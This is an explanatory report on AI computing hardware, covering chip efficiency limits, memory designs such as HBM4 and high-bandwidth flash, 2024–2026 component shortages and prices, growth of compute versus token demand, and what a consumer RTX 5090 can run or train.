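Fu also pointed out that released models reflect older hardware. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, which came out in 2020, and that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 in 2024 on about 100,000 H100s, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release.

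Dettmers was therefore judging models trained mostly on chips designed before Blackwell when he called the improvements of 2025 unimpressive. The first of the one or two years he said remained has now passed. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training computation was growing fivefold per year, and its index of model capabilities was still rising at the faster rate that began with reasoning models in 2024. The largest known data center had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, about 15 times that of the cluster used to train GPT-4.5. Rubin's effect on frontier models is not yet visible.

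His forecast that rack-level gains would run out in 2026 or 2027 also looks too early. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than arithmetic capacity, which suggests that improvements in memory and links could still bring large gains.

### The physical limit on efficiency

Ho and colleagues tried to calculate how far the efficiency of conventional chips can rise. They start from Landauer's principle, a result in physics according to which erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor that switches reliably needs ten to several hundred times more. Chips also spend energy charging the wires between transistors, so the energy of one operation is:

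E = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues assumed that one 4-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors and charges the same number of wires, each 12.5 to 190 nanometers long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. At the middle of these ranges, the transistors together use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and so do the wires. They sampled many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

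To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy used by a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit is then about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or roughly 200 times what the H100 achieves. The one-standard-deviation range is wide, from about 40 to 1,000 times.

If efficiency kept rising by 40% per year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s. At the 12% per year that NVIDIA has managed for 16-bit arithmetic since 2022, reaching it would take almost half a century. Physics is therefore unlikely to stop progress in arithmetic efficiency soon, and engineering difficulty will probably matter much more.

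The calculation leaves out reading and writing main memory, which already uses far more energy per number than arithmetic does. It also covers only conventional digital chips. Reversible circuits, which recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, could in principle exceed the limit, as could optical connections between circuits or computing inside the memory.

Electricity has so far been a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, compared with about $30,000 for the chip. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore reduce the cost of computation by up to a factor of ten, even if energy efficiency stayed the same.

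### Designs for faster or larger memory

Engineers are working on several ways around the memory limit. Most of the figures below come from Ma and Patterson, who work at Google. Those for Cerebras and Groq come from *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | Capacity | Bandwidth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, one stack as used in Rubin | 36 GB | 2.4 TB/s | in production |
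| High-bandwidth flash, one stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s, reading only | in development |
| Processors inside memory chips | lower than normal memory | 5–10 times normal per watt | chips exist, hard to program for large models |
| Processors next to memory chips | same as normal memory | 2–5 times normal per watt | first products for ordinary memory |
| Processor underneath an HBM stack | same as HBM | same as HBM, at a half to a third of the power | proposals |
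| Cerebras CS-3, one wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | in use |
| Groq, one chip | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | in use |

#### HBM4

HBM is fast because it has many connections. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, twice as many as earlier generations. The wires must be short, so the stack has to sit right at the processor's edge. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that only two of the processor's four edges are available for HBM, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the system. Manufacturers therefore add capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory.

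Taller memory stacks are harder to make. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks work but only 85% of 16-layer stacks. A stack also can't be taller than the processor beside it. The industry raised the maximum height from 720 to 775 micrometers, which leaves room for 16 layers. Fitting more would require even thinner layers or hybrid bonding, which joins layers without the usual metal bumps. Memory companies have repeatedly postponed hybrid bonding because it is expensive and often fails.

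Power also limits memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, HBM4 delivers 41 GB/s per watt, so Rubin's 19.2 TB/s takes about 470 watts, a quarter of the GPU's total. Doubling the bandwidth with the same technology would take another 470 watts.

HBM has also become more expensive, with its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rising by 35% between 2023 and 2025, even before the 2026 shortage. Ordinary memory became much cheaper over a similar period. NVIDIA nevertheless plans to put about 1 TB of HBM on each Rubin Ultra, compared with 80 GB on the A100.

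#### High-bandwidth flash

Flash is the memory that stores files in phones and laptops. High-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed and SK Hynix is helping to develop, stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips. One stack could hold all 500 GB of Kimi K2.6's parameters, which would otherwise take up the memory of two Rubin GPUs. Ma and Patterson note that flash capacity still doubles every three years.

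Flash wears out when a program writes to it too often, so it can't hold the KV cache, which grows with every token. Flash works well for a model's parameters, which don't change during inference, and for large collections of documents or code that a model searches.

Reading from flash is also slow to start. A request takes microseconds, at least ten times as long as with HBM, and returns at least 4,096 bytes. If the delay is 5 microseconds, the chip needs about 2,000 requests of that size under way at once to get the full 1.6 TB/s. An ordinary model uses its parameters in a fixed order, so the chip can request them in advance. This is harder with a mixture of experts, because the experts for each layer are chosen only when the token reaches it.

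High-bandwidth flash thus mainly solves the capacity problem. It reads about as fast as a standard HBM4 stack but may use up to twice the power. Researchers were still studying how well it would serve language models when *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* appeared in September 2026.

#### Processors in or near memory

Another approach is to build small processors into the memory chips, as Samsung, SK Hynix and the French company UPMEM have done. These processors use little energy to read the memory around them, but each can reach only its own bank of 32 to 64 MB. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters would have to be split into more than 2,000 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. Processors made with memory manufacturing processes are also slow and power-hungry, and they take up space that could be used for storage.

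Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor on a separate chip close to the memory. This design gains less bandwidth per watt, but each piece of the model can be 16 to 32 GB, so the same model needs only five to nine pieces. Marvell sells such a device for ordinary memory.

Memory is closest to a processor when it is stacked directly on top. Connections can then cover the whole surface instead of only the edges, so a custom design could offer more bandwidth than HBM. A simpler version puts arithmetic circuits into the base layer that every HBM stack already has. This keeps HBM's bandwidth but uses less power because the data travels a shorter distance. Heat is the main obstacle, since a stack has less surface to cool and memory tolerates heat badly. Decode needs little arithmetic, so designers could run the processor slowly to keep it cool.

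#### Chips that keep the model on board

Cerebras and Groq avoid external memory by holding the model in SRAM, the fast memory that other chips use for caches. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. That processor can do about 6 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with nearly 300 for an H100, so a much larger share of its circuits stays busy during decode.

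SRAM takes up so much space that Cerebras's wafer-sized chip holds less data than a single HBM4 stack can. Golden and colleagues calculate that running Llama 3.1 70B takes 2 to 576 chips, depending on the type, with Groq's at the upper end. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew SRAM, and both Cerebras and Groq later had to add external memory.

Golden and colleagues measured how fast these machines generate text when running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with few simultaneous requests. Cerebras needed 23% of the H100's time per token, and Groq needed 30%. Cerebras was only about four times as fast as the H100, although its memory has 6,000 times the bandwidth. In theory, it could read the model's 16 GB in less than a microsecond, so other delays must limit its speed.

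The advantage also depends on the workload. Golden and colleagues modeled the performance of Llama 3.1 70B with texts of 128,000 tokens. In their models, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches, while GPUs and TPUs became competitive for large ones. Groq looked attractive for decode until they counted the time its many chips spend communicating.

A Cerebras machine also draws 80% of its maximum power when idle, compared with 20% for GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. It had to be busy about a third of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. Software has been another obstacle. Golden and colleagues took about a year and a half to get a Llama model running on nine Groq racks, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

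#### Faster links

Chips that share a model exchange only small messages during decode, so Ma and Patterson argue that message delay matters more than link bandwidth. They suggest networks in which messages pass through fewer switches, even if this lowers total bandwidth, and chips that write small incoming messages directly into on-chip memory. NVIDIA already sells switches that add up partial results as they pass through, which saves a round of messages.

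Ma and Patterson also suggest that a chip could stop waiting for a late message and use an earlier result, if the quality of the answer doesn't suffer. The larger memories described above would help too, because a model that fits on fewer chips requires fewer messages between them.

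## Which parts of an AI chip are in short supply

An AI chip combines a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins the two. Only a few companies make each part, and a shortage of any part limits how many chips the industry can ship. Packaging was the scarcest part in late 2024 and HBM in 2025. By late 2026 the shortage had spread to ordinary computer memory.

### From wafer to finished chip

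NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them by printing the circuits onto silicon wafers and cutting the wafers into dies. Engineers call these logic dies to distinguish them from memory dies. TSMC does about 90% of the world's production on the most advanced manufacturing processes, which have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm, with smaller numbers for newer processes.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. TSMC then joins memory and logic in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes TSMC's version, CoWoS, which places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The interposer is needed because an ordinary package can't fit enough connections between the logic and the memory.

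Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. A chip that ships at the end of December therefore contains logic dies made in early September. The HBM has to arrive in time for packaging, and if it is late, packaging is delayed.

### Packaging in 2024, memory in 2025

At the end of 2023, TSMC could package roughly 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers per month. The four designers wanted more, and in late 2024 and early 2025 they took nearly all of its CoWoS output. TSMC eased the shortage by raising its capacity to 35,000–40,000 wafers per month by the end of 2024 and to 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025.

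HBM became the main bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI compared the world's supply of each component with the amount that went into the four designers' chips that year:

| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Advanced logic (3–5 nm) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |

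These shares are estimates because the designers don't publish how many chips they make. Epoch AI calculated the number of chips by dividing the designers' revenue by estimated prices, then worked out the materials from each chip's size and memory. Its components explorer gives a lower share for packaging, 80–85%, after TSMC's expansion. Both packaging figures are far above the share for logic.

The four designers' share of HBM rose partly because US export controls removed Chinese buyers from the market, so the high share alone doesn't prove a shortage. But the designers also needed much more memory per chip. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 GB of HBM and its B300 has 288 GB, so selling the same number of chips would have taken about twice as much memory. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the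 ASML machines to equip them.

Advanced logic was easier to get because most of it goes into phones, PCs and networking equipment. If the four designers had doubled their use in 2025, their share would have risen from 12% to 24%, and other buyers would have lost about a seventh of their wafers. AI companies can get those wafers by paying more. They could not have doubled their use of HBM this way, because hardly anyone else was buying it.

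Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, so AI chips will take a larger share of the newest production lines. Supply can still grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer TPUs are also faster, the computing power it shipped doubled.

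### What the components cost

The four designers spent about $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI breaks the spending down as follows, with ranges that reflect uncertainty about the cost of the component in question:

| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
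| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

If the cost estimates for all four components are wrong in the least favorable directions, the ranges for HBM widen to 42–62% and 54–73%. These overlap, so the increase is likely but not certain.

Designers can outbid other buyers for logic because it makes up a small share of an AI chip's component cost. If TSMC charged 50% more for logic dies, the components of an average AI chip would cost about 7% more. A 50% increase in the price of HBM would add more than 30%.

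### Why more HBM means less ordinary memory

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer and phone. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same sort of wafers, so a wafer used for HBM is not available for PC or server memory.

HBM also uses wafers less efficiently than ordinary memory. Its dies need room for vertical connections through the silicon, and some stacks fail when the manufacturer bonds the layers together. Micron has told investors that a gigabyte of HBM3E, the generation in the B300, takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in current computers. The 288 GB in one B300 therefore displaces roughly 860 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

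Memory companies can move existing production lines to HBM fairly quickly, but this worsens the shortage of ordinary memory. The switch also becomes less attractive as ordinary memory gets more expensive. If a gigabyte of HBM takes up three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, it has to sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer, before the extra cost of stacking. Higher prices for ordinary memory therefore push up the price of HBM too.

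The companies need new factories to make substantially more of both, and these take years to build. The analysis firm Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028.

### Memory prices in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier, to nearly $200 billion, and shipments grew about 4% from the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 specifies these periods in *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Many news reports, including TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, put the two percentages side by side, although they cover different periods.

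Another analysis firm, TrendForce, put quarterly DRAM revenue growth over the same period at 24.5% (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Shipments grew 4%, so the price per gigabyte rose about 20% in three months.

Flash memory revenue grew over the year mostly because prices rose. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue rose about 400% while the amount of storage sold rose 14%, so the average price per gigabyte more than quadrupled.

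HBM started the shortage, but revenue from ordinary memory has since risen faster. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), which covers Counterpoint's DRAM report, says that HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, while revenue rose 500% for DDR, the type used in PCs and servers, and nearly 400% for LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones.

Counterpoint attributes part of this to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling other software. Much of that software runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), so data centers need more of them. According to Counterpoint, cloud AI systems used to have four GPUs for every CPU, now have two, and are moving toward one. Each CPU in NVIDIA's Rubin racks also has 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. At the third-quarter average of $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte, that memory would cost roughly $23,000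 per CPU.

According to SemiAnalysis, the KV caches of agents' long coding sessions fill up the HBM, so operators move some of the caches to DRAM or flash drives and bring them back when needed. A shortage of HBM therefore also raises demand for DRAM and flash.

According to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in the fourth quarter, but more slowly. It forecasts that contract prices will rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM, or 15–20% with HBM included. Long-term contracts cap the price of almost half of all purchases, and makers of PCs and phones can hardly afford to pay more.

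Analysts at Counterpoint expect prices to stay high throughout 2027 because new factories will take time to open and long-term contracts keep prices from falling. In May, Epoch AI also expected HBM to remain the bottleneck through 2027. The memory companies have little reason to build factories faster, since they earn record profits while supply is short, and a factory that opens after demand has weakened could lose money for years.

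### China's separate supply chain

China has had to build much of this supply chain for itself. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion, before new US export controls closed the market. Some finished chips still reach China. Epoch AI notes that a US rule from January 2026 lets NVIDIA export up to half as many H200s to China as it has sold in the United States, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Chinese companies are fairly strong in ordinary memory: CXMT had 9% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and YMTC shipped 16% of the world's flash storage. China is much weaker in AI chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus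 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States.

### How fast total capacity is growing

Despite these shortages, the world's stock of AI chips has grown very quickly. Epoch AI has published several growth rates that seem to conflict:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
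|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | 3.4× | trend as of May 2026 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4.1× | trend as of May 2026 |
| Computing capacity added per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Total 8-bit computing capacity | 2.6× | one year, published November 2026 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | one year, published November 2026 |

The two figures for total computing capacity differ mainly because growth has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter grew at roughly a sixfold annual rate in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold per year since. The total reacts to such a change with a delay, as a short calculation shows. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times as large as in 2024. If we set the total at the end of 2024 to 1 and ignore chips that companies have retired, we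 get:

| Year | Added during the year | Total at the end of the year | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3.0× |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5-fold | 5 | 8 | 2.7× |

Growth averages 3.4-fold per year for 2024 and 2025, the same as the May estimate, and the 2026 result is close to the November figure of 2.6-fold. Bogaart and colleagues point out that some of the data suggest a further slowdown since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

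Li, however, calculated the 4.6-fold growth from chip sales and the Inference Performance Index mentioned earlier, which covers a chip's memory and links as well as its FLOP/s.

The links between GPUs can greatly affect how fast each GPU generates tokens. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), a page by an investment firm, cites a SemiAnalysis measurement of NVIDIA's B200 running the model DeepSeek R1. The chip generated 941 tokens per second per GPU in a standard server with 8 GPUs, and 4,130 in a rack that links 72. Both systems have the same FLOP/s per GPU.

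The world's AI chips were about 1.8 times as useful for agents per unit of 8-bit arithmetic as they had been a year earlier. Memory bandwidth can explain only a small part of this gain, because it rose just slightly more than 8-bit speed between the H100 and the B200 (2.4-fold versus 2.3-fold). Larger memories and the move from 8-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks are more likely causes.

No hardware figure reflects improvements in software. Wing also reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same model between February and May 2026, after three software changes. The gain was so large mostly because the chip had been running badly before.

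### Whether demand is growing faster

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could generate with the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of all AI computing capacity at the time. The estimate assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, and write answers of 1,000 tokens:

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
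|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

Making the prompt 16 times longer cuts the output by a factor of 40. A shift from short questions to long coding sessions can therefore use up capacity even if the number of answers stays the same.

Actual use was well below these limits. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and the research group Exponential View put the worldwide total at about 5 billion. Both figures probably include prompt tokens. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, the worldwide total includes less than 600 million output tokens per second, about 3% of what the GPUs could generate at that prompt length. The real margin is smaller, because companies also use these GPUs for training and many leading models are probably larger than Kimi.

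Epoch AI also estimated how much software engineers might use if everyone worked like the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 per day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. There are around 30 million software engineers in the world, and just under half use AI daily:

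30 million × 0.47 × 1 million ≈ 14 trillion tokens per day ≈ 160 million per second

30 million × 0.47 × 25 million ≈ 350 trillion tokens per day ≈ 4 billion per second

Both demand figures assume prompts of 25,000 tokens. At that length, the GPUs could generate 6 billion tokens per second, which is more than either figure. Epoch AI's conclusion that the GPUs would struggle to meet this demand assumes prompts of 128,000 tokens instead.

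Growth in token use is the stronger reason to expect a shortage. The number of tokens Google processes and Exponential View's worldwide total have both risen about tenfold per year. If potential demand from engineers also grew tenfold per year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, the higher estimate would exceed capacity in less than five months and the lower one in a little over three years. If capacity grew 4.6-fold per year, the higher estimate would exceed it in about six months and the lower one in about four and a half years.

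The tenfold growth probably overstates how much more hardware people need. Google and other companies processed those tokens even though their hardware grew much more slowly, so they must have used smaller models, more efficient software or chips that had been idle. Epoch AI doesn't know which models produced the tokens, so it can't say how fast demand is growing for models of a fixed size.

By May 2026, Anthropic had lowered its usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times, both signs of a shortage. Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps exceeding supply, the largest models will become more expensive and most people will move to smaller models, which are improving quickly.

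The biggest AI companies can partly avoid the shortage by buying a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster, while the world total tripled in 2025. Most of the world's AI computing power still belongs to other users, so the two companies can keep growing faster than the industry for some time, though not indefinitely.

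## What a consumer graphics card can and cannot do

The GeForce RTX 5090 is NVIDIA's fastest consumer graphics card. It launched in January 2025 at $1,999 and belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200 data-center chip. People who run language models at home often use cards like this one, and the card's memory limits which models they can run.

### The RTX 5090 next to a data-center chip

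NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB of GDDR7 memory and 512 data connections between the memory and the processor. GDDR7 is cheaper than HBM because it consists of separate chips on an ordinary circuit board, so the card needs no interposer and no advanced packaging. Each connection carries 28 billion bits per second, which gives the bandwidth:

512 × 28 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,790 GB/s, or about 1.8 TB/s

A single HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, four times as many as the whole card, and delivers more bandwidth even though each connection is slower. The table compares the card with an H100 and with NVIDIA's current Rubin chip. Link speeds are totals for both directions.

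| | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | about 300 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs | 0.13 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | about 210 | 989 | 4,000 |
| Power | 575 W | 700 W | about 1,800 W |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | about $30,000 in 2023 | no public list price |

Rubin has about 9 times the RTX 5090's memory, 11 times its memory bandwidth and 19 times its arithmetic speed, and uses three times the power. The largest difference is in the links between GPUs, which are 23 times faster on Rubin. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, so multiple cards must exchange data over PCI Express, the general-purpose connection inside a PC.

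NVIDIA also advertises 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the card. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and applies only when the program can skip half of them because they are zero. It is of little use for estimating how fast the card generates text for one user.

### Which models fit

Epoch AI estimated the largest model that a card can hold with a simple sum:

memory used = weights + KV cache + overhead

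Epoch AI assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of models stored in 4-bit form with some scaling factors. It allowed about 7.1 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2.1 GB for the software. By this estimate, the older RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and the RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion.

Both limits are probably too low. Epoch AI converted the RTX 5090's 32 GB to 29.8 GiB, but graphics card makers already use "GB" to mean GiB. RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026), a record of a home-built computer, lists 24,576 MiB on a 24 GB card, which is exactly 24 GiB. The cache allowance is also larger than recent models need. Chowdhury's figure for Llama 3 70B, which shares keys and values between attention heads, works out to about 1.3 GB for 8,000 tokens at 8 bits per number. With both changes, the RTX 5090 could hold about 57 billion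 parameters.

A dense model with 70 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, still doesn't fit. Its weights take up 35 GB at exactly 4 bits each and about 38 GB in practice, while the card has 34.4 GB in decimal units. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 to 17 GB, which leaves plenty of room for long texts. Reasoning models need that room because they write at length before they answer. Epoch AI notes that some average 20,000 tokens per answer, for which its formula gives 15 GiB of cache instead of 6.6 GiB.

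The bandwidth then limits the speed for a single user:

1,790 GB/s ÷ 16 GB ≈ 110 tokens per second

Real programs run slower. Chen measured 31% to 72% of rated bandwidth on the A100 and the L40S, and at those percentages the consumer card would generate 35 to 80 tokens per second. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* also found severe software bottlenecks that extra memory could not overcome. Even 35 tokens per second is several times faster than most people read, but it is slow for a coding agent that generates tens of thousands of tokens per task.

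### Running models that are larger than the card

#### Offloading to system memory

A program can keep part of a model in the PC's ordinary memory, a technique called offloading. The CPU then does the arithmetic for that part, or the program copies the weights to the card when it needs them. Both are slow because a typical desktop reads its memory at only about 90 GB/s, and the PCI Express link to the card carries about 64 GB/s in each direction.

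Suppose 28 GB of the 70-billion-parameter model is on the card and the CPU handles the other 7 GB:

28 GB ÷ 1,790 GB/s + 7 GB ÷ 90 GB/s ≈ 16 ms + 78 ms = 94 ms per token

That is about 11 tokens per second, compared with 51 if everything fitted on the card. The fifth of the weights that doesn't fit takes up more than four fifths of the time. Reading a prompt slows down much less, because the program can copy the 7 GB to the card once and use it for all the prompt's tokens.

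A mixture of experts suits offloading better than a dense model does, because each token uses only a few of the experts. The program can keep the attention layers, which every token needs, on the card and leave most of the experts in system memory. *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next in Strata on an RTX 4090* (Ganglani, 2026) describes running a model with 125 billion parameters on a 24 GB card at about 100 tokens per second, if the system memory is fast enough. At that speed and a memory bandwidth of 90 GB/s, the program could read at most 0.9 GB from system memory per token, or fewer than 2 billion 4-bit parameters. For a dense model of the same size, it would have to read about 40 GB per token, which would take almost half a second.

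#### Several cards

Two RTX 5090s have enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter model, which can be split between them in the same two ways as between two H100s. With half the layers on each card, a single user gets no more than 51 tokens per second. The cards exchange only about 16 KB per token, so PCI Express is fast enough.

Splitting every matrix evenly between two cards doubles the limit to 102 tokens per second. The cards must combine their results twice in each of the 80 layers, or 160 times per token. If each exchange takes 20 microseconds, they add 3.2 ms to the 9.8 ms reading time, and the speed falls to about 77 tokens per second.

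This approach is impractical at home for the largest open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, at 500 GB, would need about 16 RTX 5090s, which together can draw 9 kW.

#### Unified-memory computers

Some computers have one pool of memory that both the CPU and the graphics processor use, so a model doesn't have to fit on a separate card. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, has 128 GB with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s. Apple launched its Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip in 2025 with up to 512 GB and 819 GB/s. These machines can hold much larger models than the RTX 5090, but they read them more slowly. For the 70-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, the limits for a single user are:

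| Setup | Fast memory | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 with offloading | 32 GB | 11 |
| Two RTX 5090s, half of the layers each | 64 GB | 51 |
| Two RTX 5090s, half of every matrix each | 64 GB | 102, or about 77 with exchanges |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 8 |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | up to 512 GB | 23 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 96 |

A DGX Spark is even slower than a single RTX 5090 with offloading on this model. It makes more sense for mixture-of-experts models with 100 billion parameters or more, because it can hold all the experts and has to read only a few of them per token. Both machines also do arithmetic more slowly than the RTX 5090, so a user who gives them a long document waits longer for the first word.

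### Why frontier training is out of reach

A common training setup stores the following for each parameter:

2 bytes (16-bit weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy of the weight) + 8 (two running averages for the optimizer) = 16 bytes

Training state, which includes the gradient from the backward pass, can take 16 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, the 32 GB on an RTX 5090 can hold the training state of a model with 2 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB, as much as 500 of these cards can hold. Leaner setups use 10 or 11 bytes per parameter.

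Time is an even bigger obstacle. A well-run training program might get 10¹⁴ FLOP/s out of the card, about half of its 16-bit peak. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of recent frontier models, would take:

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹² seconds ≈ 32,000 years

The table applies the same speed to known models, even though none of them would fit in the card's memory during training. The figure for SmolLM3 comes from the earlier calculation and the others from Epoch AI, which calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

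| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 2 × 10²³ | 63 years |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 years |

Training even a small model like SmolLM3 is therefore a job for a data center. Volunteers could in principle pool thousands of cards, but home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center, a problem covered in the next section.

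Smaller training jobs are realistic. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about two weeks on one card. Owners can also adapt an existing model to a new task by leaving its 4-bit weights unchanged and training a small set of extra parameters alongside them. For a 32-billion-parameter model with 1% extra parameters, the weights take up about 16 GB and the training state about 5 GB, which leaves some memory for intermediate results.

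### How far single-card models trail the frontier

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. It included models of up to 28 billion parameters for the period when the RTX 4090 was the top card and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to the scores of the best single-card models over time and another to those of the frontier models. The average horizontal distance between the lines is the lag:

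| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | people's choices between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

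The longer lag on LM Arena may mean that small models are better at exams than at ordinary conversation. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The four measures are not independent, since the Artificial Analysis index included two of the others. On LM Arena, single-card models were improving faster than the frontier, gaining 125 points per year compared with 80. At those rates, the small models would have caught up within two years, which is implausible, so the trends are unlikely to hold for long.

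The method could also make the lag look too long. Epoch AI left out models that need offloading or quantization below 4 bits per parameter, and says including them would probably shorten the lag modestly.

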